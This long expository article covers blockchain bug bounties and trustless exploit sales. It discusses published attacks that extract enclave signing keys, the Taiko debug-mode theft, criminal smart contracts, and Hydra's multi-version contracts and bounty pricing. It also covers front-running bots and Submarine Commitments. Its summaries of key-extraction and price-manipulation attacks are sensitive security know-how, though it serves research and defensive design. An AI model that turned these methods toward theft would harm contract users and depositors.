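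In such a sale, the checker determines what is valid, the hash lock forces the researcher to deliver the exploit, and the contract requires the project to pay. As in Maxwell's protocol, both sides rely on the blockchain and on whoever wrote the checker. The project must also trust that Intel designed a processor that keeps its signing key secret.

### How researchers extracted the signing keys

That last assumption soon proved false. *SgxPectre Attacks* (2018) describes what its authors believed to be the first theft of attestation keys from Intel's own signed enclaves. Modern processors predict which instructions come next and start executing them early. A wrong prediction leaves traces in the cache, and an attacker who steers the predictions can make those traces depend on a secret. Intel issued an update that blocked the attack, and its attestation service began to flag processors without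 the update.

In 2020 Stephan van Schaik, Andrew Kwong, Daniel Genkin and Yuval Yarom published another attack, SGAxe, which also extracted attestation keys and let them sign fake attestations that looked genuine. In an exploit sale, a dishonest seller with such a key could skip the checker and sign a statement that it had accepted her exploit. The project would then pay $1 million for an encrypted file that contained no exploit.

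Attacks that only read an enclave's memory don't harm a seller who runs the enclave herself, but they would let an attacker steal exploits from a marketplace where researchers send them to someone else's enclave. On Secret Network, a blockchain for private smart contracts, users similarly encrypt their data to a key that every validator's enclave holds. *How Stuff Gets eXposed*, a survey of SGX attacks, cites it as an example of a real system that Intel's updates failed to protect. According to Blockworks, researchers extracted the master key by running a full node, which anyone can do, and could use it to decrypt every private transaction on the ledger. If those transactions had contained exploits for sale, any buyer with a vulnerable processor could have read them without paying.

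Other attacks change what the enclave computes. A timeline on the blog Unmitigated Risk lists CacheWarp, from 2023, as the first software attack to defeat the protection against such changes in SEV-SNP, AMD's counterpart to Intel's technology. A seller with this type of attack could try to make the real checker accept a worthless exploit. If that worked, the processor would sign a genuine attestation of the wrong result.

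### The physical attacks of 2025

In 2025 several teams showed that the equipment for a physical attack on an enclave costs far less than the roughly $170,000 given by one earlier estimate. Until then, people who built on enclaves could argue that such attacks needed a well-equipped laboratory. The teams used an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between a memory module and the rest of the computer and exposes the traffic. Two of the attacks, WireTap and Battering RAM, worked on the DDR4 memory found in older servers. According to Trail of Bits' *After Wiretap and Battering RAM*, the manufacturers have confirmed that they will not patch the weaknesses.

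In the third, *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) extended the method to current servers with DDR5 memory. They built their setup for under $1,000 from second-hand parts, using tweezers and a simple soldering iron. The attack exploits a shortcut in how server processors encrypt memory. If the processor writes the same data to the same place twice, the encrypted version is the same both times, so an eavesdropper can tell when the data repeats but can't read it.

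That is enough to steal a signing key. To sign an attestation, the processor looks up entries in a table, using a few bits of a secret number at a time. Chuang and colleagues recorded the encrypted form of each entry as the processor filled the table, then watched which entries it read back. The sequence of reads from a single signature gave them the secret number, from which they derived the key. The machine was fully updated, and Intel's system rated it as trusted. With the key, they could sign any attestation, for code running on any computer.

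So a seller could spend less than $1,000 on equipment and forge a claim on a $1 million bounty. The project would see the right checker, a valid signature and a processor in good standing. It would find out only after paying that the file was worthless.

Intel has said that a software update can't change the memory encryption in its current processors. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says that the company plans no mitigation because SEV-SNP isn't designed to stop physical attacks. Both companies expect enclaves to run in data centres whose operators the users trust. Some blockchain projects now accept attestations only from machines they can confirm are in such a data centre.

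This repair weakens the sealed-glass design for exploit sales. In that design the researcher keeps the enclave herself, and it doesn't have to hide the exploit from her because she already knows it. If the project insists on a machine in a data centre, she must upload the exploit to hardware that someone else can physically reach. She probably has little to fear from a large cloud company, but she is again trusting a third party with a secret worth $10 million.

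### A genuine attestation of the wrong thing

In June 2026 a thief took about $1.7 million from Taiko, a blockchain that settles its transactions on Ethereum, without breaking any hardware. Taiko relied on enclaves to sign statements about its current state, and a contract on Ethereum accepted statements from any enclave with a valid attestation. BlockSec's *~$4.1M Lost* (2026) traces the theft to two mistakes.

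Taiko had left a private key in a public code repository. The key identifies Taiko as the publisher of its enclave software. The attacker used it to start Taiko's own approved program in debug mode, a setting for developers in which the machine's owner can read and modify the enclave's memory. Debug mode doesn't change the program's hash. The processor recorded the setting in the attestation, but the contract didn't check that field. The attacker copied the enclave's key out of memory, used it to sign a false statement, and got the contract to release the money.

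A bounty contract with the same gap would be just as easy to rob. The seller could run the real checker in debug mode and change its result from "invalid" to "valid" before the enclave signed it. This is the easiest break here to prevent, since the contract only has to reject debug attestations, but that check is one more piece of code the project has to get right.

### One bitcoin as bait

Oasis, a company whose Sapphire network runs smart contracts inside SGX enclaves, responded to the 2025 attacks with a public challenge. It put one wrapped bitcoin, a token that tracks the price of bitcoin and was then worth roughly $100,000, at an Ethereum address whose private key a Sapphire contract had generated inside an enclave. Anyone who extracted the key before the end of 2025 could keep the coin. The contract had no function for revealing the key, and even the authorised owner could only send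 the coin back to Oasis's vault. Kelkar, Babel and colleagues (2023) call a key like this encumbered, because someone can use it under set conditions without knowing it.

Oasis's bounty needed no reports, triage or severity ratings, because if the coin moved anywhere except to the vault, someone had broken the enclave. The money was already in place, so a winner didn't need Oasis to approve a payment, although Oasis could have withdrawn the coin first. A winner also didn't have to explain the exploit, so Oasis could have paid $100,000 to learn that its enclaves were breakable without learning how.

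There appears to be no public report of anyone taking the coin, but this is only weak evidence that Sapphire is secure. Oasis used the older version of SGX, which lacks the repeating encryption that TEE.fail depends on, and restricted who could run the relevant machines. Anyone who could still break Sapphire would have had to weigh the $100,000 against whatever else the same attack could reach on the network.

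*CrudiTEE* (2024) proposes a bounty for partial thefts of a wallet's key. The system splits the key into shares and keeps them in separate enclaves. An attacker who has stolen some of the shares can prove this to a contract and collect a reward that depends on how many they hold. The contract then immediately cancels all the current shares. The owner learns of a partial break before it becomes complete, and the attacker can't take the reward and then sell the shares to a thief. The buyer of an ordinary exploit lacks this protection because a project can't fix a flaw as quickly as a wallet can replace its key.

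### Criminal buyers

A contract that pays for stolen key shares would work just as well for a buyer who wanted to use them. Ari Juels, Ahmed Kosba and Elaine Shi explored this danger in their 2016 paper *The Ring of Gyges*. Juels and Shi also helped design sealed-glass proofs. The paper describes criminal smart contracts, which would pay strangers for leaked documents, stolen cryptographic keys or even physical crimes such as arson. Stolen keys suit these contracts particularly well because a computer can test whether a private key is correct, which leaves the buyer and seller nothing to dispute. A checker can verify exploits in the same way, whoever the buyer is.

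One reply is that criminals and governments can already buy exploits without smart contracts. Brokers have traded them for years. In 2019, the broker Zerodium advertised up to $2.5 million for a way to take over an Android phone without any action by its owner. Brokers handle the trust problem by relying on their reputations and paying in instalments, which stop if the manufacturer fixes the flaw too soon.

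I think this reply has limits, because an anonymous criminal lacks a broker's reputation. A legitimate project that cheats a researcher risks bad publicity and perhaps arbitration in London. Two criminals who have never met can't threaten each other with either, so they stand to gain more from automatic enforcement than the projects and researchers that bug bounties are meant for.

How much this matters depends on what the exploit attacks. A phone exploit is worth little to a finder who has nobody to spy on, so she needs a buyer. A safe way to sell to bad buyers could therefore bring more of these exploits to market. The finder of a smart contract exploit doesn't need a buyer because she can take the money herself, and no thief would pay her more than the contract holds. A criminal market would mostly attract finders who are willing to sell to a thief but afraid to steal and launder the money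 themselves.

A public offer also warns its target. A company that sees a reward for its signing key can replace the key, and might try to collect the reward by handing over the old one. Criminals could avoid this by making offers privately, but then they would reach fewer sellers.

None of this gives the project behind the $10 million contract much reason to avoid funding a bounty. Hash locks and enclaves are public technology, so criminals can use them whether or not the project offers one. The project's published checker might save a criminal buyer some work, though a condition like "the contract's balance ends up in my account" isn't hard to write. The project can control whether a funded, legitimate offer is already available when someone finds the flaw.

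## Hydra: a contract that pays when its versions disagree

OpenZeppelin, which maintains a widely used library of smart contract code, once gave projects a ready-made bounty contract for funding such an offer. It held a reward and paid anyone who broke an invariant, a condition that should always be true of a working contract. According to OpenZeppelin's *Bounty*, the project had to write a function that checked all of its contract's invariants. A researcher who made that function return "false" could collect the reward.

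In a tutorial, the developer Guimaraes shows how a claim works against a contract that locks up users' ether, Ethereum's currency, until a date they choose. The invariant is that the users' recorded balances add up to the total the contract has locked. The researcher asks the bounty contract for a fresh copy of the target, so nothing she does affects real deposits. She locks 3 ether in the copy, and the check still passes. She then locks another 6, which overwrites the record of the first deposit instead of adding to it. The balances no longer match the total, so the check fails. She claims the reward of 20 ether without anyone having to read a report or rate its severity.

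*Open Zeppelin v2.0 Security Audit* (Whinfrey, Cowgill and Fontaine, 2018) found a serious flaw in OpenZeppelin's bounty contract that let a stranger copy a researcher's transactions, offer a higher fee and collect the reward first. An owner who saw a claim coming could also cancel the bounty and take the money back after the researcher had revealed the bug but before she got paid. OpenZeppelin removed the contract from its library in 2018 because the problem required "a heavy redesign".

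Fixing this would still have left two weaknesses. An invariant catches only the failures its author thought of. The check in the tutorial compares totals, so it would miss a bug that let one user withdraw another's deposit, as long as the totals still matched. The bounty also leaves the real contract open to the same exploit, so a researcher who could drain $10 million from it would have to prefer the reward.

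Hydra, which Breidenbach and colleagues released in 2017 and published in full the next year, is designed to remove both weaknesses. It detects bugs without a list of forbidden outcomes and makes most of them useless to a thief.

### Several versions behind one contract

Hydra adapts N-version programming, an old technique for systems such as spacecraft. Separate programmers write the same program from one specification, and all the versions run on every input. The system uses the majority's answer, so a mistake in one version doesn't change the result.

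Stopping is usually acceptable for a smart contract, so Hydra requires all the versions to agree. A coordinating program, the meta-contract, holds all the money and deals with the users. The versions hold no money and respond only to the meta-contract.

Suppose the $10 million contract has three versions, A, B and C, and A has an arithmetic bug. When a user with 5 coins asks to withdraw 6, A subtracts 6 from 5, gets an enormous number instead of a negative one, and approves the withdrawal. B and C would reject it.

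1. The researcher asks the meta-contract for 6 coins from an account that holds 5.
2. The meta-contract passes the request to A, which tells it to send the coins. It sends them and records the instruction.
3. It passes the same request to B, which refuses.
4. Because A and B disagree, the meta-contract reverts the call. This undoes everything that happened since the request arrived, including the payment of 6 coins.
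5. It pays the researcher the bounty and opens an escape hatch, a mode in which normal business stops and the project can return the deposits to their owners.

If all three versions had given the same instruction, the payment would have gone through. The meta-contract carries out each instruction only once, since otherwise the three versions would pay every user three times. It also fetches outside information only once. If A requests a price from another contract, the meta-contract fetches the price, records it, and gives the same figure to B and C.

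Each version keeps its own records, and the meta-contract doesn't compare them, so a bug might corrupt A's records weeks before anyone notices. The danger is limited because no money can leave until all three versions give the same instruction.

Hydra doesn't count a disagreement caused by one version running out of gas, the unit in which Ethereum charges for computation. The sender of a transaction decides how much gas to buy, so a cheat could buy enough for two versions to finish but not the third, then claim the bounty for a bug that doesn't exist. Hydra rewrites each version so that rejecting a request looks different from running out of gas.

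This design avoids the fair-exchange problem without a zero-knowledge proof. The researcher submits her exploit by running it against the contract, which detects the disagreement and pays her in the same transaction. Everyone can then see how the exploit works, but the contract has already stopped serving customers. Someone could still copy her claim while it is pending, and Hydra has a separate defence against that. Publishing the bug could also hurt other projects. If one of them uses A's code without B and C for comparison, a thief can try the same exploit there.

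The owner of the $10 million contract can't decide whether the finding deserves payment. Both sides still have to trust the meta-contract's code and the blockchain's network. Users also have to trust the escape hatch, which needs special care because the three versions don't protect it. Breidenbach and colleagues suggest sending the deposits to an audited multi-signature contract, whose key-holders would control all $10 million until they returned it.

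### The price of stopping

Breidenbach and colleagues argue that people who use financial systems prefer a halt to a wrong answer. Stock exchanges, for example, suspend trading after certain unusual price movements. When thieves began to exploit a flaw in the Parity wallet in 2017, a group of friendly hackers used the same flaw to move other users' money to safety. The owners had to wait weeks and rely on the group's goodwill to get their money back, but they approved.

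A halt can be expensive in other cases. If the $10 million contract makes loans, borrowers may need to add collateral on the day it closes. The halt could also have a trivial cause, such as A rounding a fraction of a cent up and B rounding it down. The difference would be too small to be worth stealing, but the first user to trigger it would collect the bounty and shut down the contract. A competitor might trigger it even without a bounty.

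The versions therefore need a specification that settles such details, including the order in which they read balances and send money. A more detailed specification means fewer false alarms, but it also gives the programmers less room to differ, and Hydra relies on them making different mistakes.

### The exploit gap

Breidenbach and colleagues measure Hydra's protection by the exploit gap, which is how much rarer inputs that break the whole contract are than inputs that break at least one of its versions:

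gap = P(an input breaks at least one version) / P(an input breaks the whole contract)

An input breaks the whole contract only if every version gives the same wrong answer. If one in 50 faulty inputs breaks the whole contract, the gap is 50.

If each of *N* versions fails independently on a random input with probability *p*, all of them fail with probability *p*^*N*, and at least one fails with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. Three versions with *p* = 0.1 all fail on one input in 1,000, while at least one fails on 271 in 1,000, so the gap, which is the ratio of the two, is 271. The inputs are those that bug hunters try, which are much more likely to cause a failure than ordinary withdrawals.

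### How large the bounty has to be

The pricing rule concerns someone who has found a bug in version A but hasn't yet found an exploit that also works on B and C. She can claim the bounty now, or keep quiet and look for one. If she waits, an honest hunter may report a bug first, which would open the escape hatch and leave her with nothing.

Her decision depends on who is likely to win that race. Let λ_H be the rate at which all the honest hunters together find bugs that break some of the versions. Let λ_M be the rate at which the attacker finds bugs of any kind. Only one in *gap* of her bugs breaks the whole contract, so she finds full exploits at the rate λ_M / gap. Breidenbach and colleagues model both searches as Poisson processes, in which finds arrive at random moments but at a steady average rate. In a race between two such processes, each side's chance of winning is its share of the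 combined rate:

P(attacker wins) = (λ_M / gap) / (λ_H + λ_M / gap) = 1 / (α · gap + 1)

Here α is λ_H / λ_M, the honest hunters' work rate divided by the attacker's. If she wins, she takes the contract's whole balance, so waiting is worth balance / (α · gap + 1) to her on average. Claiming is the better choice if

bounty > balance / (α · gap + 1).

Breidenbach and colleagues estimate a gap of about 4,400 for three versions, based on an experiment at NASA. If the attacker works as fast as all the honest hunters combined (α = 1), her chance of finding a full exploit before any of them finds a partial one is 1 in 4,401. That fraction of $10 million is about $2,270, so any larger bounty should persuade her to report the bug. Immunefi's 10% guideline would set the bounty at $1 million.

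The table applies the rule to the $10 million contract with α = 1. The independent versions each fail with probability 0.1.

| Versions | Gap if independent | Minimum bounty | Gap in the NASA data | Minimum bounty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 19 | $500,000 | 79 | $125,000 |
| 3 | 271 | $36,800 | 4,409 | $2,270 |
| 4 | 3,439 | $2,910 | 34,546 | $290 |
| 5 | 40,951 | $244 | 282,605 | $35 |

With a single version the gap is 1, and the formula gives half the balance, or $5 million. That figure is too low because the formula applies only to partial bugs, and a contract with one version has none. Anyone who finds a flaw can exploit it at once, so the bounty would have to exceed the full $10 million. A researcher who breaks all three versions of a Hydra contract can also exploit it at once, so Hydra gives her no financial reason to report the flaw, though it makes such a discovery much less likely.

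### Who would hunt for $35?

The last row of the table is hard to believe because the rule treats the honest hunters' work rate as fixed, when it surely depends on the size of the bounty. Few professionals would spend a week searching five versions of a contract for $35. If a low reward drives most honest hunters away, α falls and the attacker can wait with less risk that someone else will claim the bounty first.

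The minimum bounty depends heavily on how fast honest hunters work compared with the attacker. With three versions and the NASA gap, it is $2,270 if they match the attacker's pace, about $222,000 if they work at a hundredth of it, and about $1.85 million at a thousandth. With no honest hunters, it is the whole balance. A project would therefore have to set the bounty high enough to attract many hunters, but the formula doesn't give that amount.

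Breidenbach and colleagues call α = 1 a very conservative assumption, since it treats a single attacker as equal to everyone else combined. That seems reasonable for a famous contract that hundreds of people examine, but much less so for an obscure one, where the only person studying the code may be a thief. If several attackers work separately, the rule has to account only for the fastest, but a gang that pools its findings counts as one faster attacker.

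The model also assumes that each bug the attacker finds is independent of the ones she found before. In practice, after finding a bug in A, she would check the same function in B and C first, since whatever confused one programmer may have confused the others. Her chance of completing the exploit would then be better than 1 in 4,401, so the bounty would have to be larger.

The model also leaves out the risk of prison, the difficulty of laundering money, and any wish to do the right thing, all of which make claiming the bounty more attractive and so lower the amount required. Breidenbach and colleagues acknowledge that people don't always behave as the model predicts, but they consider relying on it safer than relying on hackers' honesty. The $2,270 is therefore best read as the answer to a simplified problem. The more useful result is that a bounty worth a small fraction of the contract's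 balance can work if full exploits are rare and many honest people are looking for bugs.

### Building it

To test the design, three of the researchers each wrote a version of a token contract, which records who owns units of a digital currency. They used Solidity, Serpent and Vyper respectively, the main languages for Ethereum contracts at the time. They worked separately from an agreed written specification, then ran all three programs on the same inputs to look for differences. They did the same for a betting game based on the Monty Hall problem, in which one player hides a prize behind one of several doors and the other guesses where it is. The token went live on Ethereum with a bounty of $3,000.

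Each version contained several bugs. One programmer misunderstood the token standard. Other bugs came from integer overflows, off-by-one counts in the betting game, and a newly discovered quirk of Ethereum that lets one contract quietly increase another's balance. A thief could have exploited any of these in an ordinary contract, but none appeared to work against all three versions. The sample is small, and the programmers were security researchers who knew what the experiment was for, but the result is direct evidence that people who write the same short contract make different mistakes.

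Breidenbach and colleagues also found many gaps in their original design of the betting game when they wrote its rules in enough detail for three programs to match. A project could improve its specification this way, and benefit from comparing the versions, without putting Hydra on a blockchain.

The researchers also built a tool that automatically rewrites a compiled contract to interact with the outside world through the meta-contract. They checked every contract used on Ethereum between December 7, 2017 and February 7, 2018. The tool could handle 76% of about 350,000 distinct contract codes, but only 61% of the 21 million transactions, because busier contracts were more likely to use instructions it didn't support. The most common obstacle, an instruction that copies a contract's own code into memory, appeared in 14% of the codes and 27% of the transactions.

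To check whether the rewriting changed what contracts do, the researchers replaced each contract in Ethereum's official test suite with a Hydra version. Hydra did not support the instructions used in 6% of the tests, and it passed all the others. Such testing matters because no second version checks the meta-contract or the rewriting tool, so a mistake in either could expose the whole balance, however many versions the project has paid for.

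Running three versions costs less than three times as much as running one, at least for simple operations, because the user pays Ethereum's fixed transaction fee of 21,000 gas only once. The meta-contract added about 8,000 gas, or 8 cents at early 2018 prices. The betting game came closer to triple the cost because each version stores its own copy of the data at 20,000 gas per item. For most projects, the main expense would probably be paying programmers to write, test and maintain every version.

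### Do programmers make the same mistakes?

Critics of N-version programming had raised this question decades before Hydra. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson published an experiment in which separately written programs failed on the same inputs more often than chance would explain. Part of a specification may be hard for everybody, and programmers who learned from the same books may choose the same wrong solution.

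The NASA experiment, which Dave Eckhardt and colleagues published in 1991, also gave disappointing results. They tested 20 versions of one program from six starting states. In the worst case, a majority vote among three versions cut failures by only a small factor. Most engineers concluded that the extra versions weren't worth the money.

Breidenbach and colleagues used the same data to calculate how often all three versions would fail, instead of two out of three. The experiment had recorded, for each number from 0 to 20, the share of inputs that broke exactly that many programs. If an input broke ten of the 20 programs, for example, the chance that it would break all three members of a randomly chosen trio is (10 × 9 × 8) / (20 × 19 × 18), or about 11%. If it broke only two programs, it could never break all three. Averaged over all the inputs, this gives the gap of 4,409, compared with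 7 for a majority vote on the same data.

The gap for three versions averaged 4,400 but ranged from 74 to 14,845 across the six starting states. For the $10 million contract with α = 1, the minimum bounty would be about $133,000 at the lowest gap and about $670 at the highest. The lowest gap came from the starting state in which the programs failed least often. This may be a coincidence, but it could also mean that once the careless errors are gone, the remaining errors are ones that everyone makes. In that case, the gap for a contract that has already passed several audits would be closer to 74 than to 4,400.

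However, the experiment did not record whether programs that failed together gave the same wrong answer. Hydra loses money only if they do, so the true gaps were probably larger. Nobody can say how far these figures apply to smart contracts, which are shorter than flight software and have attackers who choose inputs to cause harm.

Breidenbach and colleagues also judged whether separate versions would have disagreed in nine well-known contract failures. They thought so in six cases, including The DAO, whose re-entrancy mistake depended partly on the programming language. They were unsure about two failures of the Parity wallet, and they didn't expect separate versions to help in the ninth case, where a contract exceeded Ethereum's gas limit. They made these judgements in hindsight, about versions that nobody wrote. The two uncertain cases account for about three quarters of the money affected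 in all nine.

### When every version is wrong in the same way

Writing several versions exposes a rule in the specification that the programmers read differently, but not a rule that is clear and wrong, because every version will follow it. Suppose the specification for the $10 million contract lets users collect a reward for each month their money has been on deposit, but doesn't stop them from collecting for the same month twice. If all three programmers implemented that rule correctly, a thief could collect for the same month repeatedly, and the meta-contract would approve every payment because the three versions agreed.

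Price manipulation gets past Hydra for a similar reason. Suppose the contract lends up to half the value of a borrower's collateral and gets that value from an exchange. An attacker deposits a million tokens that normally trade at $1, briefly pushes the price to $10 with a burst of purchases, borrows $5 million, and never repays it. The meta-contract fetches the $10 price once and gives it to every version, and each correctly calculates that she may borrow $5 million. Letting each version fetch it separately wouldn't help, because they would all get the same manipulated price. An invariant such as "no price may move more than 20% within an hour" might stop it, so the older approach can catch attacks that Hydra misses.

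Hydra also did not support contracts that use DELEGATECALL, an Ethereum instruction that lets a contract run another contract's code as if it were its own. Projects use it to share libraries and to make contracts upgradeable. In an upgradeable contract, the main contract keeps the money and the records, and the project can later point it to new code. The instruction appeared in 6% of the contract codes in the survey but in 13% of the transactions, and Breidenbach and colleagues rated it hard to support. Even if Hydra supported it, three versions that call the same library would all inherit its bugs.

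If a Hydra contract allowed upgrades, anyone able to replace the code of one version could make it disagree with the others on purpose and collect the bounty, and anyone able to replace all three could take the deposits. The contract would therefore need to control who can install upgrades, and users would have to trust those people. In return, the project could repair a faulty version and reopen the contract instead of closing it for good.

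### Versions written by an AI model

AI models could remove most of the cost of writing extra versions. A project could ask one model for the contract in three languages and have working drafts the same day. However, the drafts might be less independent than three people's work, because a model that gets a token standard wrong in one language may make the same mistake in the others. Using models from different companies should help somewhat, although they were probably trained on much of the same public code.

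Even modest overlap between the versions' failures would remove most of the savings on the bounty. If one faulty input in ten makes all the versions fail in the same way, the gap is 10, and the $10 million contract needs a bounty of about $909,000. That is nearly the 10% that Immunefi recommends for an ordinary contract. Adding a fourth or fifth version wouldn't reduce the bounty if the new version failed in the same way on those inputs.

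A project also can't measure this overlap by counting how often its versions disagree, because versions that share a mistake agree with each other, just as correct ones do. Finding shared mistakes requires an independent source of right answers, such as a mathematical proof that the code meets its specification or a version by a skilled person who hasn't seen the others. Mixing human and AI authors might be a sensible compromise, since their mistakes are more likely to differ.

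### What became of Hydra

Philip Daian, one of Hydra's designers, announced the project in November 2017 and said it was still at an early stage. He invited people to play with the code but warned them not to trust it with their funds (O'Leary, 2017). The team planned to raise the $3,000 bounty as the token contract went through more review.

In slides from August 2018, Breidenbach and colleagues put the bounty at 3 ether, then worth about $1,000. Three ether had been worth about $3,000 in February, so the bounty's dollar value probably fell because ether's price did, not because anyone withdrew funds. The slides listed the betting game as still in progress and gave a more ambitious example, in which a four-version contract holding $1 billion would need a bounty of only $30,000.

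Development seems to have stopped before that talk. The ecosyste.ms record of the project's public code, *IC3Hydra/Hydra*, dates the last change to March 2, 2018, four months after the first release. The code still included a warning that it was an early research prototype. Its sample script for launching a bounty lists four versions of the token, and two of the file names contain the same programmer's name. This suggests that even the designers found it hard to recruit enough independent programmers.

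In their later account, Breidenbach and colleagues said they still wanted to measure how independent the failures of real contracts are, have outsiders audit the meta-contract, and make the versions cheaper to write and run. Measuring independence is difficult without real projects that use Hydra, and a project has little reason to adopt Hydra until someone has measured the benefit.

It is unclear whether anyone claimed the 3 ether or the team took it back. An unclaimed bounty would be weak evidence about the pricing rule. The rule concerns people tempted to hold out for a large balance, and few people would have left one in a contract whose own designers had warned against it.

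## Front-running of bounty claims and Hydra's defence

A Hydra contract pays whoever first makes its versions produce different results. A new claim spreads across Ethereum's network and waits in the mempool, the pool of transactions not yet in a block. While it waits, anyone who runs a node, including a rival, can read the claim and the exploit inside it. A block builder chooses which transactions go into the next block and in what order, and usually gives the best places to whoever pays most.

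Front-running means seeing someone's pending transaction and getting one's own placed ahead of it. A rival who knows nothing about the bug can copy a pending bounty claim and substitute his own address. It is much harder to stop a rival who has already found a bug and sends his own claim.

### Bots that copy

Copying a transaction takes no skill, because software does it. Paradigm's *Ethereum is a Dark Forest* (2021) describes generalized front-runners, bots that test pending transactions with their own address substituted and send any copy that makes a profit. In August 2020, staff at Paradigm, an investment firm, tried to recover about $12,000 in tokens that someone had sent to the wrong place, where anyone could withdraw them. They hid the withdrawal inside a contract that worked only after a separate transaction activated it, and planned to get both transactions into the same block. The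 withdrawal slipped into a later block, and a bot took the tokens within seconds of the attempt, after they had sat untouched for about eight hours.

Two months earlier, bots had copied a much larger rescue. The trading protocol Bancor found that anyone could take tokens from some of its users' wallets, so it started taking them itself for safekeeping. According to 1inch's *Bancor Network Hack 2020* (2020), the team moved $410,194 and two bots took $135,229. Bancor then offered the bots' owners a bug bounty to return the money, as The Block's *DEX protocol Bancor suffered security vulnerability, migrated $455K worth of user funds* reports, although the owners hadn't found the bug.

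The exchange SushiSwap lost more in April 2023. A researcher reported a flaw in a new Sushi contract through Immunefi, which automatically closed the report because the contract wasn't on the bounty's list. Sushi reopened it 20 minutes later and said it was already working on the problem. The researcher then tried to rescue 100 ether from the most exposed user. Sushi's *RouteProcessor2 Post Mortem* (2023) describes how bots saw the transaction in the mempool, replayed it and drained about 1,800 ether within seconds. Sushi's technology chief blamed the researcher, who replied that hacking a contract to protect it is usually the wrong thing to do (Blockworks' *SushiSwap Smart Contract Bug Leads to $3.3M Hack*).

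About 795 of those 1,800 ether went to block rewards because the bots had bid against each other for the earliest place. The same thing happened on November 18, 2026, when a thief attacked sBOLD, a savings product run by K3 Capital. Radar Digital's *Ethereum* (2026) reports that one copying bot took $1.91 million of the $3.42 million lost. Block builders received about $1.78 million, more than three times what the original attacker kept, and passed nearly all of it to the network's validators.

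A researcher can't protect a claim just by paying a higher fee, because a bot that spent nothing on finding the bug can bid almost the whole bounty and still profit. To outbid the bot, she would have to give up nearly all of her reward.

Some bot owners return the money. In July 2023 one of them front-ran an attack on the exchange Curve and gave back $5.4 million (Fortune (2023)). In January 2026 a block builder received 1,023 ether from an attack on the protocol Makina. It returned about 920 and kept a 10% bounty under an agreement for such rescues (AMBCrypto's *Makina recovers majority of funds from exploit* (2026)). CryptoSlate objects that users now depend on profit-seeking companies whose accountability is unclear. The person who found the bug has even less protection, since returned funds go to the project and its users.

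### Bug withholding

Hydra's pricing rule assumes that an attacker who keeps quiet about a partial bug gets nothing if someone else reports one first. Breidenbach and colleagues realised that front-running removes this risk and allows an attack they call bug withholding. An attacker who has found a bug in version A of the $10 million contract keeps it secret, watches the mempool, and looks for an exploit that works on all three versions. If an honest researcher's claim appears there, he gets his own claim placed ahead of it and takes the bounty.

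Let *q* be the chance that he finds a full exploit before anyone else claims. If he does, he takes the contract's balance, and otherwise he takes the bounty. On average he expects

*q* · balance + (1 − *q*) · bounty.

Reporting the bug at once would earn him only the bounty. Waiting is worth *q* · (balance − bounty) more, which is positive whenever the balance is larger than the bounty. To make immediate disclosure more profitable, the project would need a bounty of more than $10 million, the same as for a contract with a single version.

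However, the gain from waiting can be very small. If the gap matches the NASA data and the attacker works as fast as all the honest hunters combined, *q* is 1 in 4,401. With a $1 million bounty, waiting adds about $2,000 to his expected payoff, and he would lose that advantage if his front-running failed more than about once in 500 attempts. With a $10,000 bounty, waiting is more profitable as long as he wins more than about 77% of the races. Withholding is therefore most tempting when the bounty is small, and Hydra's main attraction was that small bounties would be enough.

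### Why commit-and-reveal is not enough

The usual defence against copying is commit-and-reveal. The researcher first sends the contract a commitment, which is a hash of her exploit, her address and a random string. Some blocks later she sends the exploit and the string. The contract checks them against the hash and pays whoever committed first. A bot can't learn the exploit from the hash, and if it copies the exploit when she reveals it, its commitment will come after hers on the blockchain.

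The commitment has to include the claimant's address. Otherwise a bot could copy the hash, get its copy placed first, and later copy the revealed exploit and string. *Front Running Prevention in Contracts with a Proof Submission* gives sample code that ties the hash to the sender. In Speedrun Ethereum's *Getting Front-Run on Purpose*, a developer tried to be front-run in a live demonstration but couldn't, because an AI coding assistant had written the contract to let people reveal only their own commitments.

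*Commitment Against Front-Running Attacks*, a game-theoretic study, finds that this simple protocol prevents the most severe attacks, though it requires a second message and a delay. But it doesn't stop an attacker who is already withholding a bug. When a researcher sends her commitment to the bounty contract, he can see that someone is about to claim. Without knowing what she found, he can commit to his own bug, pay for an earlier place in the block, and reveal the bug later.

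An earlier version of the study, by Canidio and Danos, mentions a different protocol, which relies on the honest claimant being someone who would rather see the reward destroyed than paid to an attacker. Destroying a disputed bounty would deny it to both the withholder and the researcher. Two honest hunters could also both lose the reward if they found bugs at about the same time.

### Submarine Commitments

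Hydra defends against front-running by hiding the fact that anyone has committed at all. The technique first appeared as "submarine sends" in a blog post by Hydra's designers (Hacking Distributed (2017)), and the Hydra paper calls it a Submarine Commitment. It relies on Ethereum's CREATE2 instruction, which lets one contract create another at an address computed from the creator's address, a number called the salt, and the new contract's code. Anyone who knows these can work out the address and send money there before the new contract exists.

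1. The researcher picks a random key and hashes it together with her own address. With this hash as the salt, she works out where the bounty contract would create a small forwarding contract, which can only pass its money on to the bounty contract.
2. She sends a deposit to that address. Nothing exists there yet, so the transaction looks like an ordinary payment to a new wallet.
3. She waits until the payment is too deep in the blockchain for an attacker to rewrite the blocks after it and insert his own commitment ahead of hers.
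4. She sends the bounty contract her key, her exploit and the number of the block that holds the deposit. The contract recomputes the address and checks that the money arrived in that block.
5. The bounty contract creates the forwarding contract and collects the deposit through it. After a further delay, in case someone with an earlier commitment has yet to reveal it, the contract pays the bounty.

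The check in step 4 stops a withholder from sending a deposit after seeing another claimant's reveal and pretending he sent it earlier. The check cost about $2 in fees at early 2018 prices. To avoid this fee, the contract could accept each claimant's block number without checking it and let rivals prove it false. Whoever did so would receive the false claimant's deposit.

The deposit also has to blend in with other payments. Breidenbach and colleagues found about 200 similar payments to new Ethereum addresses in a typical 25-minute window, ranging from a tiny fraction of an ether to about 10. A researcher who picks a plausible amount is hard to spot, as long as nobody connects her sending address with bug hunting. The team rejected the simpler idea of hiding real commitments among fake ones, because other people would have no reason to pay for fakes and a sudden burst of them from the researcher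 would give her away.

### How large the deposit must be

A withholder who can't see commitments can still make his own in advance and hope that one is in place when an honest claim surfaces. Each commitment expires after Δ blocks, so he has to keep making new ones and pay a deposit each time. Breidenbach and colleagues show that this loses money on average if Δ is at least 4 and

deposit > 10(Δ + 1) / (9*n*) · bounty,

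where *n* is the number of blocks in the period during which the honest claim will arrive, with every block equally likely.

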